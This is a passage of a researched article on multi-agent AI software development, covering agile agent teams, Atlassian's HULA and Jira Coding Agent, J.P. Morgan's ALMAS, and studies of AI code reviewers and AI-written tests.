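The bare model's score is another weak point in this kind of comparison. GPT-3.5 alone solved 77.5% of MBPP in the FlowGen paper but 52.2% in the AgileCoder paper, although both used 427 problems. Nguyen and colleagues used an older version of the model for AgileCoder, and Lin and colleagues found that older versions did far worse alone, while the FlowGen teams' scores hardly changed. Against the higher baseline, AgileCoder's gain on MBPP would shrink from 29 points to about three.

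### When the process gets in the way

The process might matter more for larger pieces of code. In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*, Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025) from the same laboratory at Concordia University in Montreal asked a waterfall team to write 100 Python classes. A class combines data with the functions that work on it, and it counted as correct only if all its functions passed their tests.

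The team produced a smaller share of correct classes than a plain prompt with GPT-4o-mini (21% versus 35%) and DeepSeek-V3 (32% versus 46%), and about the same share with Claude 3.5 Haiku (22% versus 21%). The team did help Haiku with individual functions, raising the share of correct ones from 37% to 63%. But the plain prompt had left undefined names in 51 of Haiku's 100 classes, compared with three for the team. An undefined name is often just a missing import, which rarely takes an architect agent to fix.

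Stricter code may again explain some of the failures. With GPT-4o-mini, the number of classes with a ValueError, which programs often raise when they reject an input, rose from 7 to 25. Some of this strictness would be welcome in a real product. Shafin and colleagues didn't try Scrum, so their study shows only that adding roles and documents can make the result worse.

In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025), Ha, Kien and colleagues tested an agile team alongside two other processes, one of them the V-model, which pairs each development stage with a matching stage of tests. They built all three in the MetaGPT framework and ran them with four small or inexpensive models on 11 projects, including Tetris and an expense tracker.

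| Median per project | Agile | V-model | Waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed manual tests | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Running time | 450 s | 226 s | 118 s |
| Files | 37 | 19 | 13 |

The statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.041), even though the differences in test failures look very large, and Ha and colleagues call agile's advantage in quality "tentative rather than conclusive". The study ran each combination of project, process and model only once, for 132 runs in total, so luck could have decided many of the individual results.

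The design of the waterfall team matters even more. Ha and colleagues gave it no way to send work back to an earlier phase, so a bug that the tester found stayed in the program. In FlowGen, the waterfall team returned test results to the developer, and Scrum's lead was much smaller. The tasks were different, but I expect any process to benefit from letting the developer fix what the tester finds.

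### Plans that change

Sprints are meant for projects where the team learns something along the way. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues tested that idea more directly in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026). In their system, LATTE, a lead agent makes a plan and the other agents can add tasks as they discover what is needed, although they aren't organized as a Scrum team. The researchers also ran a version with a plan fixed from the start, and MetaGPT's sequence of five roles. All the teams used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which are much stronger than the models MetaGPT originally used.

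| Accuracy | Changing plan | Fixed plan | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring an unfamiliar dataset | 96% | 88% | 75% |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 100% | 44% | 32% |
| Extending a library from a full specification | 40% | 40% | 6% |
| Overall | 80% | 58% | 34% |

The changing plan helped most with debugging, where nobody knows at the outset what is broken. It made no difference to accuracy when the specification listed every function in advance. The authors were testing their own system and designed the tasks themselves, but this is the pattern one would expect if replanning is useful only when there is something to learn. It would also explain why extra sprints did so little for AgileCoder on HumanEval, where each problem comes with a complete description. MetaGPT's result shows that better models don't rescue a rigid sequence. (Researchers have also examined in detail how runs of MetaGPT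 and ChatDev fail.)

No customer changed the requirements in any of these experiments. AgileCoder's later sprints only complete or repair what the first request asked for. At the sprint review, the Product Manager agent compares the program with acceptance criteria that it wrote itself, and no customer is there to notice if the agent has misread the request.

ProjectDev's prompts show why someone should be available to answer questions. One is just "Create a snake game", but its checklist includes animations, visual effects and a restart option. Another asks for press releases in a "media format styled with interlink internal fixed character-length metadata". A human developer would ask the customer what that means, but AgileCoder's agents have nobody to ask. AgileGen, a system described by He and colleagues, does involve the user, by writing requirements in Gherkin, a structured form of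 plain English that a program can turn into tests. For the library, a requirement might read "Given that another borrower has reserved the book, when I renew it, then the site refuses."

The experiments also end when the program runs, but most software has to change for years afterwards. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark for maintaining code, notes that a crude fix and a clean, adaptable one can pass the same tests. The difference appears only when someone builds on them. FlowGen and Shafin's team produced tidier code by some automatic measures, but nobody later modified it, so it is unknown whether the tidiness would have saved any work.

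Newer benchmarks of longer development are much harder than single tasks. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), agents build a series of features in the same codebase, where their earlier mistakes can affect later work. Across 12 leading models, scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38% in continuous development. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with AgileCoder, found that GPT-5.2 solved 73% of the single issues in an established benchmark but only 23% of SWE-EVO's own tasks, which require coordinated changes across many files. Those tasks are also bigger, so the gap doesn't measure the difficulty of maintenance alone. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and current ones would probably do better on both kinds of task. Still, a series of dependent changes is a far better test of whether sprints help than a small function that checks whether a dictionary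 is empty.

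## ALMAS and HULA: agents inside a company's development tools

ALMAS, from the research group of the bank J.P. Morgan, and HULA, from the software company Atlassian, are designed for teams that already have a backlog, an issue tracker and a large codebase, whereas AgileCoder's agents begin with an empty folder. Both systems take work items (single entries, such as a user story or a bug report) from Atlassian's issue tracker, Jira, and deliver code to Bitbucket, Atlassian's service for storing and reviewing code. They differ mainly in when a person steps in. ALMAS's agents hand over to a developer after repeated failures, while HULA needs an engineer's approval at every stage.

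### Six agents at J.P. Morgan

Tawosi, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ALMAS*, present a design with six main agents and a prototype of most of it.

| Agent | Work |
|---|---|
| Sprint | Clarifies a request, splits it into subtasks with acceptance criteria, and estimates their effort from past examples |
| Supervisor | Chooses a language model for each subtask and keeps track of what the agents do |
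| Summary | Describes the code in plain language |
| Control | Uses the descriptions to find the code that a subtask concerns |
| Developer | Coordinates the agents that write code, compiles the result and runs unit tests |
| Peer | Reviews the code for bugs, security holes and poor performance, and writes a report for a person |

The Supervisor Agent chooses among models of different sizes, prices and specialities. In the library project, it might give the wording of the confirmation e-mail to a small model and the change to the catalogue service to a large one. This can save money even if the small model often fails. Suppose an attempt costs c with the small model and s with the large one, and the small model succeeds with probability p. Trying the small model first, and the large one only after a failure, costs on average

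c + (1 − p)s,

which is less than s whenever p > c/s. At a tenth of the price, the small model only has to succeed slightly more than one time in ten. But this assumes that something detects every failure.

ALMAS relies mainly on tests for that. When a test fails, the Control Agent looks for the code at fault and the agents try again. After several failed attempts (the paper doesn't give a number), a human developer takes over and gets a summary of what the agents tried. This saves the developer time, but the agents hand over only the failures they notice. If the Sprint Agent misreads a request, as in the earlier three-week example, the tests may pass anyway, and the Peer Agent's report may be the last chance to catch the mistake before the code goes live.

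### Finding the right code with Meta-RAG

Before a model can change the renewal rule, it has to find it. Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RAG on Large Codebases Using Code Summarization*, tested the method behind the Summary and Control agents. It is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to a model's prompt. Meta-RAG searches descriptions of the code instead of the code itself:

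1. The Summary Agent writes one summary for each code file, with a line about the file and a short description of every class and function in it.
2. An ordinary program checks that each class and function has a description in the right place.
3. The Control Agent reads the one-line file descriptions and makes a shortlist.
4. It then reads the full summaries of those files and returns three lists: code to read for context, code to change, and code to create.
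5. A coding agent receives the actual code on these lists. After it makes a change, the Summary Agent updates only the descriptions of the parts that changed.

For the renewal page, the first list might include the function that looks up reservations, the second the function that sets due dates, and the third the page itself.

The summaries were on average 79.8% smaller than the code, but some were still too long for GPT-4o, which could read 128,000 tokens at once. The versions of SymPy, a mathematics library, that Tawosi and colleagues used averaged about 5.2 million tokens, and the summaries of those versions averaged about 590,000. The Control Agent therefore starts with the shortlist.

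The test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An answer counted as correct only if it named the places that the project's developers had changed.

| Method | Correct files | Correct functions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 33.7% | 13.0% |
| Keyword search, then GPT-4o | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Best of six other systems with GPT-4o | 71.7% | 39.3% |
| Meta-RAG | 84.7% | 53.0% |

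That's a clear lead, although Meta-RAG still missed the correct functions for 141 of the 300 issues. The measure is strict, since a developer can sometimes fix a bug in more than one place. Tawosi and colleagues left repairing the bugs to later work, so it's unclear how many more bugs the better search would have fixed.

The reported averages are $0.97 and 59 seconds per issue. The search used 16,000 tokens per issue, which implies a price of $60 per million tokens. That is several times what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in August 2024, so the search was probably cheaper than reported. But the figure can't include the summaries, because updating them between issues meant sending the model about 139 million tokens of code, or about 460,000 per issue. A working team would spread this expense over many more tasks, because the benchmark covers only a few of each project's changes.

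Summaries may also appeal to a bank because, if an internal model writes them, an outside model can search the codebase without access to the source code. Whichever model writes the fix still needs the code, though.

### One small application

To demonstrate ALMAS, Tawosi and colleagues had the agents build a small web application that displays data on stock options. The Sprint Agent split the request into subtasks with story points, a coding agent wrote the program and its tests, and the Peer Agent reviewed them. The researchers then asked the agents to add a bar chart of average stock prices. This time the Summary Agent described the existing code and the Control Agent found the parts to change. The agents had access to Jira and Bitbucket throughout and finished both jobs.

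Every agent ran on GPT-4o, so the demonstration didn't test the choice between cheap and expensive models. The Supervisor Agent also isn't on the paper's list of agents built so far. Tawosi and colleagues don't report a case in which the agents gave up and a developer took over. They write that ALMAS finished "rapidly" but give no time. The task, a small charting program with one added feature, is an easy case for a system meant for large codebases.

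The ALMAS paper leaves the end-to-end evaluation for later and names SWE-bench as a likely test. That evaluation doesn't seem to have appeared by December 2026. ALMAS is therefore a plausible design with one well-tested component, and nobody outside the bank can tell how well the whole team of agents works.

### An engineer at every step

Atlassian tried HULA on its own engineers' work in 2024. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, describe a planner agent and a coding agent, both running on GPT-4, and count the engineer as a third agent. The work goes as follows:

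1. The engineer selects a work item and the repository it concerns.
2. The planner agent lists the files that seem relevant. The engineer can edit the list before confirming it.
3. The planner agent describes the change to each file. The engineer can edit this plan, ask for a new one with extra instructions, or approve it.
4. The coding agent writes the code and corrects it until it passes the compiler and other automatic checks, or until it reaches a limit on attempts. The engineer reviews the code and can ask for another version.
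5. The engineer opens a pull request for colleagues to review, or moves the code to a separate branch to finish it by hand.

The two agents communicate only through the engineer, who can stop a bad plan before it becomes code. This takes less work than finding the error in a finished pull request.

Before the rollout, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested the agents without any human help, on public issues and on completed work items from Atlassian.

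| | SWE-bench Verified | Atlassian's work items |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 500 | 369 |
| Median length of description | 295 tokens | 75 tokens |
| Median length of the human-written code | 220 tokens | 1,275 tokens |
| Files to change that the planner found | 86% | 30% |
| Items with code very similar to the human version | 45% | 30% |
| Items that passed all tests | 31% | – |

Atlassian's work items contained a quarter as much text as the public ones, yet the changes HULA had to make were nearly six times as long. The researchers point out that agile teams pass on much of their knowledge in meetings and chats, so a work item may contain a single line. That is enough for a developer who was at the refinement meeting, but an agent doesn't have the context from that meeting. Atlassian's items also involved more than ten programming languages, while the public ones were all in Python.

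### From 663 work items to 56 merges

Atlassian gave HULA to 260 employees in July 2024 and to 2,600 by mid-September. They could use it on more than 22,000 work items and tried it on 663, or about 3%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues recorded how far each of the 663 items got.

| Stage | Work items | Share of previous stage | Share of all 663 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HULA started | 663 | – | 100% |
| Plan generated | 527 | 79% | 79% |
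| Plan approved | 433 | 82% | 65% |
| Code generated | 376 | 87% | 57% |
| Pull request opened | 95 | 25% | 14% |
| Pull request merged | 56 | 59% | 8% |

Only 56 of the 663 work items, or 8.4%, ended in merged code. Four of the five stages have success rates of 59% or more, but each rate covers only the items that survived the stage before. To get the overall rate, one has to multiply them:

0.79 × 0.82 × 0.87 × 0.25 × 0.59 ≈ 0.08.

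Even if all five rates had been 82%, only 37% of the items would have reached the end.

The 59% merge rate is the easiest figure to misread because it covers only the code that engineers chose to submit. The main loss came earlier, when engineers saw the generated code for 376 items and dropped 281 of them, presumably including most of the worst. Even if colleagues had merged every pull request, the overall rate would have been only 14%.

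The 8% may somewhat understate HULA's usefulness. Engineers who moved the code to their own branch may have submitted it later without being counted, and even an abandoned plan can point someone to the right file. The figure may also overstate HULA's usefulness, because engineers chose which items to try and had good reason to choose easy ones. There is no figure for the same engineers working without HULA.

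Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* gives the success rate of each stage but not the overall rate. It cites the 45% similarity to human code on the public issues but omits the 30% on Atlassian's own issues. By the time of that article, HULA had produced about 900 merged pull requests, very few for a company whose engineers submitted more than 950,000 in 2024.

### Complaints and approvals

The researchers also surveyed 109 people who had reached the coding stage at least once. In their written answers, 25 complained of code that didn't work correctly and 17 of incomplete changes. Fourteen said it took a lot of effort to write detailed enough descriptions, and another 14 had trouble returning to an earlier stage. For example, an engineer might not notice that the plan had missed a file until they saw the code, and HULA made it hard to go back and add the file.

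In the survey, 61% agreed that the code was easy to understand and modify, but only 33% agreed that it solved their task accurately. Twenty-four people wrote that HULA saved time or effort. The survey left out people who had given up during planning, so the average user may have been less satisfied than the respondents.

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only 41% of the engineers surveyed agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the work item. Part of the gap may exist because engineers could correct a plan before approving it. Approving a doubtful plan was also an easy way to see what code it would produce. An approval in HULA therefore doesn't always mean that the engineer thought the plan was right.

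People may also approve a text because it reads well. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (Sands, 2026) reports an Atlassian study in which reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in prose drafts that AI had polished. The same may apply to coding plans, since they are also prose.

Each approval point uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so adding more doesn't automatically make a workflow safer. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes that people decide only at a few steps with serious consequences, while the system records each transition. For the library, this could mean that the reviewer doesn't have to approve the list of files but carefully checks a change to the loan database before approving it to go live.

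After the trial, HULA improved from solving 31% of the SWE-bench Verified issues to solving 37.2%, according to Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2025) in *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents*. On internal work items, 38.5% of its code was very similar to the human version. GPT models judged the similarity, and their scores fluctuated too much for the researchers to detect improvements of one or two percentage points. Tests for every work item would give more reliable results, but the researchers found them too laborious to build.

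### Assigning a work item to an agent in 2026

Jira now lists agents beside people in the menu for assigning work. The feature entered open beta in March 2026 and became generally available in May, according to Atlassian's *Introducing: Agents in Jira* (2026). In July Atlassian announced that teams could also assign work to Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, and introduced its own Jira Coding Agent. Under an agreement announced in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 models will power agents across Atlassian's products, according to *Atlassian and OpenAI Expand Partnership to Bring GPT-6 Models Across Atlassian Platform* (2026).

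Suppose a librarian reports that the site lets borrowers renew reserved books. A developer opens the work item, assigns it to Jira Coding Agent and selects a repository. The agent copies the repository into a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can edit files and run commands. Atlassian's *Generate code from a work item in Jira* explains that the agent may act without asking for confirmation each time. It can create and update Jira entries within the developer's permissions, but it can't delete them or merge a pull request.

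| Decision | HULA in 2024 | Jira Coding Agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | An engineer | A person or an automation rule |
| Files and plan | An engineer confirms or approves them | The documentation describes no separate approval |
| Opening a pull request | An engineer, after reviewing the code | A person, or the agent if the settings allow it |
| Merging | The team | The team |

Most of the human checking therefore now happens before the agent starts and after it finishes. Someone first has to write a good work item, and Atlassian's *Using Jira for agentic engineering* recommends including clear requirements and acceptance criteria. Someone then has to review the pull request. This saves the engineer several interruptions, but a misreading that HULA's user could have corrected in the plan may now go unnoticed until the code is finished.

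The developer who starts the session appears as the author of the pull request and its commits. If a team requires approval from someone other than the author, a second person has to look at the code. Listing the developer as the author also makes it harder to tell later which code an agent wrote, unless the team records that elsewhere.

Agents can also start without a direct request. A team can attach an agent to a column on its Jira board, so that it begins whenever anyone drags a work item there. Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents* notes that each such start uses credits, with allowances in force since 3 December 2026, so moving a work item can now cost money. Atlassian's *Work with Jira Coding Agent in automations* advises teams to begin with small, low-risk tasks, such as removing old feature flags, which are switches in the code that turn a function on or off. At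 Atlassian, the work item for an old flag includes its intended state and the places where it still appears, so the agent doesn't have to work from the one-line descriptions that HULA struggled with.

When several agents share a backlog, two of them might start on the same work item. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (2026) describes a system with about 1,600 backlog items that prevents this by requiring an agent to move an item from "To Do" to "In Progress" before it reads any code. The move is a single step that another agent can't interrupt. If the work fails, the item returns to "To Do" and goes through refinement again. In Jira itself, passing work between agents may still need extra software. In a comment on Atlassian's announcement, one user said that single-agent tasks worked well, but that hand-offs in the middle of a task got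 complicated without a person involved.

### What the outcome data measure

Ming Wu, a co-author of the HULA paper who now leads engineering for Atlassian's AI development tools, told SiliconANGLE for *Atlassian evolves Jira into an orchestration hub for developers and AI agents* (2026) that "boosting usage itself is superficial". The company's largest study of results, Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, covers Rovo Dev, a product that writes and reviews code. (SDLC stands for software development life cycle.) It compares repositories that adopted Rovo Dev with similar ones that didn't, 3,400 in total. The estimated effect is

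(A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where A₁ and A₂ are the adopters' merged pull requests per month before and after adoption, and C₁ and C₂ are the figures for the comparison group. Subtracting the second difference removes any growth that would have happened anyway, provided the two groups would otherwise have developed alike.

By this method, adopters merged 19% more pull requests. The estimate is much better than a plain before-and-after comparison, but teams chose whether to adopt, and a team may adopt a new tool just when it expects a busy few months. Faster reviews and smaller pull requests may each account for part of the increase. Atlassian hasn't yet rigorously measured quality, but it proposes using the share of changes that cause failures after release.

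Atlassian also asked more than 6,200 of its own developers how much time AI saves them. The median answer among Rovo Dev users was four to six hours a week. The median was the same among the 30 people who used only other AI tools, so the survey offers little reason to prefer one tool over another.

Individual results can be far better. An engineer at Atlassian used Rovo Dev in Jira to merge over a hundred pull requests in a couple of weeks, nearly twice as many as HULA's users had merged in two months. The tasks were of low to medium complexity, and the result comes from a company blog, which is unlikely to feature an engineer who got poor results. Still, such a number would have been hard to imagine with the models of 2024.

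None of these figures shows how many work items people assigned to an agent and then abandoned. Atlassian doesn't seem to have published a newer version of the 2024 funnel, so the 8% can't be updated. A team could work out its own figure, since Jira links each agent session to a work item. It would have to count every item from the moment it was assigned and include the time people spent reviewing code they then threw away.

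## Agents that review code

More than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involves an agent, and GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, has done over 60 million reviews, according to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026). Such agents do the job of CogniSim's quality checkers. Companies use them on tens of thousands of pull requests a week, partly because coding agents produce changes faster than people can read them.

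### Independent reviewers at LinkedIn

LinkedIn's engineers built a system in which several agents review each pull request separately, using different models and ways of reasoning, according to InfoQ's *AI Code Review at Scale* (2026). They chose this over a single off-the-shelf reviewer because one model can keep missing the same class of bugs and raising the same unimportant complaints. InfoQ does not mention assigning agents to different subjects, such as security or speed. The agents' instructions combine company-wide rules, repository conventions and guidance for particularly risky kinds of change.

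LinkedIn's code review system treats agreement among several agents as strong evidence of a problem. A problem that only one agent reports is checked separately. A final filter removes comments that are cosmetic, irrelevant, already dealt with or inconsistent with the repository's conventions. *High-Signal AI Code Review That Adapts to Your Codebase at Scale* (Chen, 2026), a conference abstract by a LinkedIn engineer, reports that the system covers roughly 10,000 repositories and usually finishes within minutes.

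LinkedIn compared 5,230 comments from 1,727 pull requests with the code that teams eventually merged and found that developers had accepted 63.9% of the suggestions. The rate was 80% for logic errors, 58.1% for bug fixes, 43.5% for refactoring and 40.6% for security. It was 100% for concurrency bugs, which appear when two operations happen at the same time. However, InfoQ doesn't give the number of comments per category, so that rate may be based on only a few comments. It also doesn't account for concurrency bugs that the agents missed.

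### Specialists at Cloudflare

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare divides the work by subject. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) counts the findings of its seven specialists over 30 days:

| Reviewer | Looks at | Findings | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | Logic errors and other faults | 74,898 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | Documentation | 26,432 | 0.6% |
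| Performance | Slow or wasteful code | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| Security | Exploitable weaknesses, exposed passwords | 11,985 | 4.0% |
| Compliance | The company's engineering rules | 9,654 | 2.3% |
| AGENTS.md | Whether instructions for coding agents are up to date | 6,878 | 0.3% |
| Release | Files that control releases | 745 | 2.6% |

Each specialist's prompt also lists what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A coordinator agent running on a stronger model then combines duplicate findings, drops speculative and trivial ones, and reads the source code when a finding looks doubtful. Code with a single warning can still be merged, but one critical finding blocks the merge. An engineer can override the system by commenting "break glass". Engineers did this 288 times in 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull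 requests).

Cloudflare's review system averages only 1.2 findings per review, but the company doesn't report how many were correct or how many defects the system missed. The totals for findings may also count some problems more than once, because the system reviews each merge request 2.7 times on average and repeats any finding that nobody has fixed.

The delivery company DoorDash also started with specialist reviewers but gave them up. In *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*, Yarger and Rogal (2026) explain that the specialists caught mechanical bugs but missed changes that broke something elsewhere, because none of them looked at the whole. Two general reviewers did look at the whole, but they divided their attention among too many things. In the current version, a "lead scout" agent lists suspicious places, and two reviewers then investigate only those.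 The system must try to disprove each comment before posting it. Nobody has run the LinkedIn, Cloudflare and DoorDash designs on the same pull requests, so it is unclear which finds the most problems.

### Tests, requirements and defects

In AgileCoder, the Tester ran programs and the Senior Developer read their code. Running code and reading it for either of two purposes gives three kinds of check, each of which misses different problems.

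Running a test gives direct evidence, but the test covers only the case someone thought of and is useful only if its expected answer is right.

A model can also compare the code with the acceptance criteria. It might find that the renewal page never sends the confirmation e-mail, even if no test covers e-mail. But superficial details can change its verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), every model tested was highly susceptible to cues that don't affect what the code does, such as a claim of authority or renamed variables. Models can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets a requirement.

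Finally, a model can look for defects without reference to any requirement. It might find that two borrowers who click at the same moment could both get the last copy, a case no criterion covered. It will miss that renewals last four weeks instead of the required three if the code is consistent about it. It may also report a fault that isn't there, and adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a report of a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

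### How many defects reviewers find

Acceptance rates leave out the defects that no agent reported. To count those, researchers need pull requests with known defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced each issue in SWE-bench Verified back to the pull request that introduced the fault. They removed issues with several origins and faults that a model judged impossible to detect from the code, which left 174. They gave these pull requests to eight reviewers built from four models and to the commercial product Gemini Code Assist.

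Their two measures are the share of known defects found and the share of comments that are useful:

detection = D / B and usefulness = (H + S) / R,

where B is the number of pull requests, D the number in which at least one comment identifies the known defect, and R the number of comments. H counts the comments that hit the known defect, and S counts other valid suggestions.

The best two reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each found about a third of the defects and did better on serious ones, finding 45.8% and 48.8%. Both criticised and revised their own reviews before submitting them, a step that raised detection for all four models tested. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a team judging it by its comments alone would have overrated it.

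The set contains only defects that the people who merged the original pull requests had missed, so finding a third of them is also better than it sounds. All the projects are in Python. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, so current models may find more. The scores also depend on the models that judged the comments. Pereira and colleagues checked one judge against three human experts on 60 comments. It agreed with the majority on 71.7% of them, but the experts often disagreed with each other too.

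Real reviews often take several rounds, and a fix in one round can introduce a defect that reviewers have to catch in the next. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested existing review tools under these conditions and found that they had consistently low recall, meaning they missed most of the defects.

### What developers do with the comments

Companies mostly report how often developers act on a comment, but they define this differently.

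| Reviewer | Comments | Acted on | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 5,230 | 63.9% | The merged code reflects the suggestion |
| DoorDash | 2,256 (serious findings only) | 60.2% | The engineer changed the code before merging |
| Uber | – | 65% | Five new reviews of the final code don't repeat the comment |
| Copilot, open source | 45,668 | 72.9% | Someone closed the discussion |
| Cursor, open source | 6,778 | 67.2% | Someone closed the discussion |
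| Codex, open source | 2,267 | 54.8% | Someone closed the discussion |

The Uber figure comes from *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025), which compares it with 51% for comments by human reviewers. The comparison is biased in the agent's favor. The human figure has the added requirement that the code's author thought the comment identified a bug, and uReview suppresses whole categories of comments that developers tend to ignore, such as those about style. Human reviewers also ask questions and explain things, which doesn't always call for a change.

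The open-source figures are from Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. A closed discussion doesn't prove that anyone changed the code. To find out why other discussions stayed open, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 in which developers had replied. The agent had objected to something the developers had done on purpose in 112 of them, and it was wrong in 67. In another 114, the developers had taken the advice but not closed the discussion. These numbers don't give an overall rate of false alarms, because developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 open comments. Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to succeed.

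Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) are more pessimistic in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. Of 281 pull requests that only agents had commented on, teams merged 45.2%, compared with 68.4% of 1,176 that only people had commented on. In 60% of the abandoned pull requests with only agent comments, fewer than a third of the comments contained anything important, judging by keywords such as those for crashes and security holes. They blame the unimportant comments for the lower merge rate, but they didn't calculate the same share for merged pull requests. Another possible explanation is that people don't comment on changes that nobody wants.

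Atlassian reports that human reviewers wrote 35.6% fewer comments after it introduced its Rovo Dev reviewer in more than 1,900 repositories. The agent may have already raised the same points, or people may have read the code less carefully after an agent had reviewed it. The number of comments can't distinguish the two. Agents also often review pull requests written by agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agents wrote 71.6% of 39,122 comments on such pull requests, and that 61.4% of the pull requests had no recorded review.

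### Why independence matters

Suppose the code for the library's website contains 100 defects and the first reviewer catches 70. If a second reviewer catches a share s of the 30 that are left, the number that remain is

100 × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − s).

If a second reviewer has the same hit rate and its misses are independent of the first one's, it catches 70% of the 30 that the first one missed and leaves 9. A second reviewer that shares the first one's blind spots and catches only a tenth of the 30 leaves 27. Even if every reviewer with those blind spots caught a tenth of whatever was left, it would take 12 of them to get below 9.

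Two candidates for second reviewer could each catch 70 of 100 defects, but one that tends to miss the same defects as the first reviewer might add only three new ones, because the first had already caught the other 67. A benchmark that tests reviewers one at a time doesn't measure this overlap, so the two reviewers with the highest scores aren't necessarily the best pair.

LinkedIn's rule about agreement also depends on the reviewers being independent, since two copies of one model might often report the same nonexistent fault. An author and a reviewer that run on the same model can also make the same misreading, as in the three-week example.

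### Does a different model help?

Models miss some of their own errors, and some models miss far more than others. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models modernise old code and then asked each one whether its new version still behaved the same. In 262 cases it didn't, and the models approved 31.7% of these. Five models missed almost none of their errors, while another five missed between 20% and 100%. The models that made the most errors weren't the worst at noticing them. A team should therefore measure how often its model misses its own errors before relying on self-review.

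*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of 30 pieces of work produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors among them. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%, or about 21 more errors. Of the errors that at least one review found, both reviews found 41% when the models differed and 52% when both were Claude.

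The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from a third developer did no better than the author's own model. Planted errors are also an imperfect test of blind spots, since they aren't the author's own mistakes.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review on mistakes the models made naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft and returned a final program, but couldn't run code. The table shows the share of correct programs.

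| Written by | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 failed 33 problems. Claude's review repaired 26 of these and GPT-5.5's own review repaired 21, so GPT-5.5 could often correct its own errors. A reviewer that can write a new program gets a second attempt at the problem as well as a look at the first. Of Claude's ten failures, each reviewer repaired three. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working programs, so having GPT-5.5 review Claude's programs gave worse results than no review.

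Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's code, but in their own results, having Claude write the program without a review worked even better and cost about half as much ($0.23 per problem against $0.44). Using a different model as the reviewer helps if that model is also good at reviewing. The reviewer does less harm if it only comments, or if someone reruns the tests after its changes.

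### Tests by the author of the code

A coding agent usually submits tests along with its code, but passing tests may falsely reassure a reviewer, because an agent that has just written a faulty function tends to treat what the function does as what it should do. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code caught only 14% of faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reported 25% for tests written independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code caught the bug. Many others would have failed once somebody fixed the bug, which is worse than having no test because the fix then appears to be wrong.

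Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't show whether the tests expect the right answers. A test that runs a faulty line and expects the faulty answer counts toward coverage as much as a correct test does. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) warns that coverage measured on buggy code may be a poor indicator of whether the tests will catch the bug.

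A separate tester that sees only the acceptance criteria avoids copying the code's faults, but 25% is still a low rate. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, but their tests caught at most about 30% of the faults. The paper concludes that people have to check the expected answers.

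Models write much better tests once somebody has found the bug. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests generated from a prompt that included the bug's description and fix caught 20 of 29 real bugs. The projects' existing tests, which people had written without knowing about the bugs, caught 5. This makes agents useful for writing tests that stop an old bug from coming back. A team can check such a test by running it on the code from before the fix, where it should fail.

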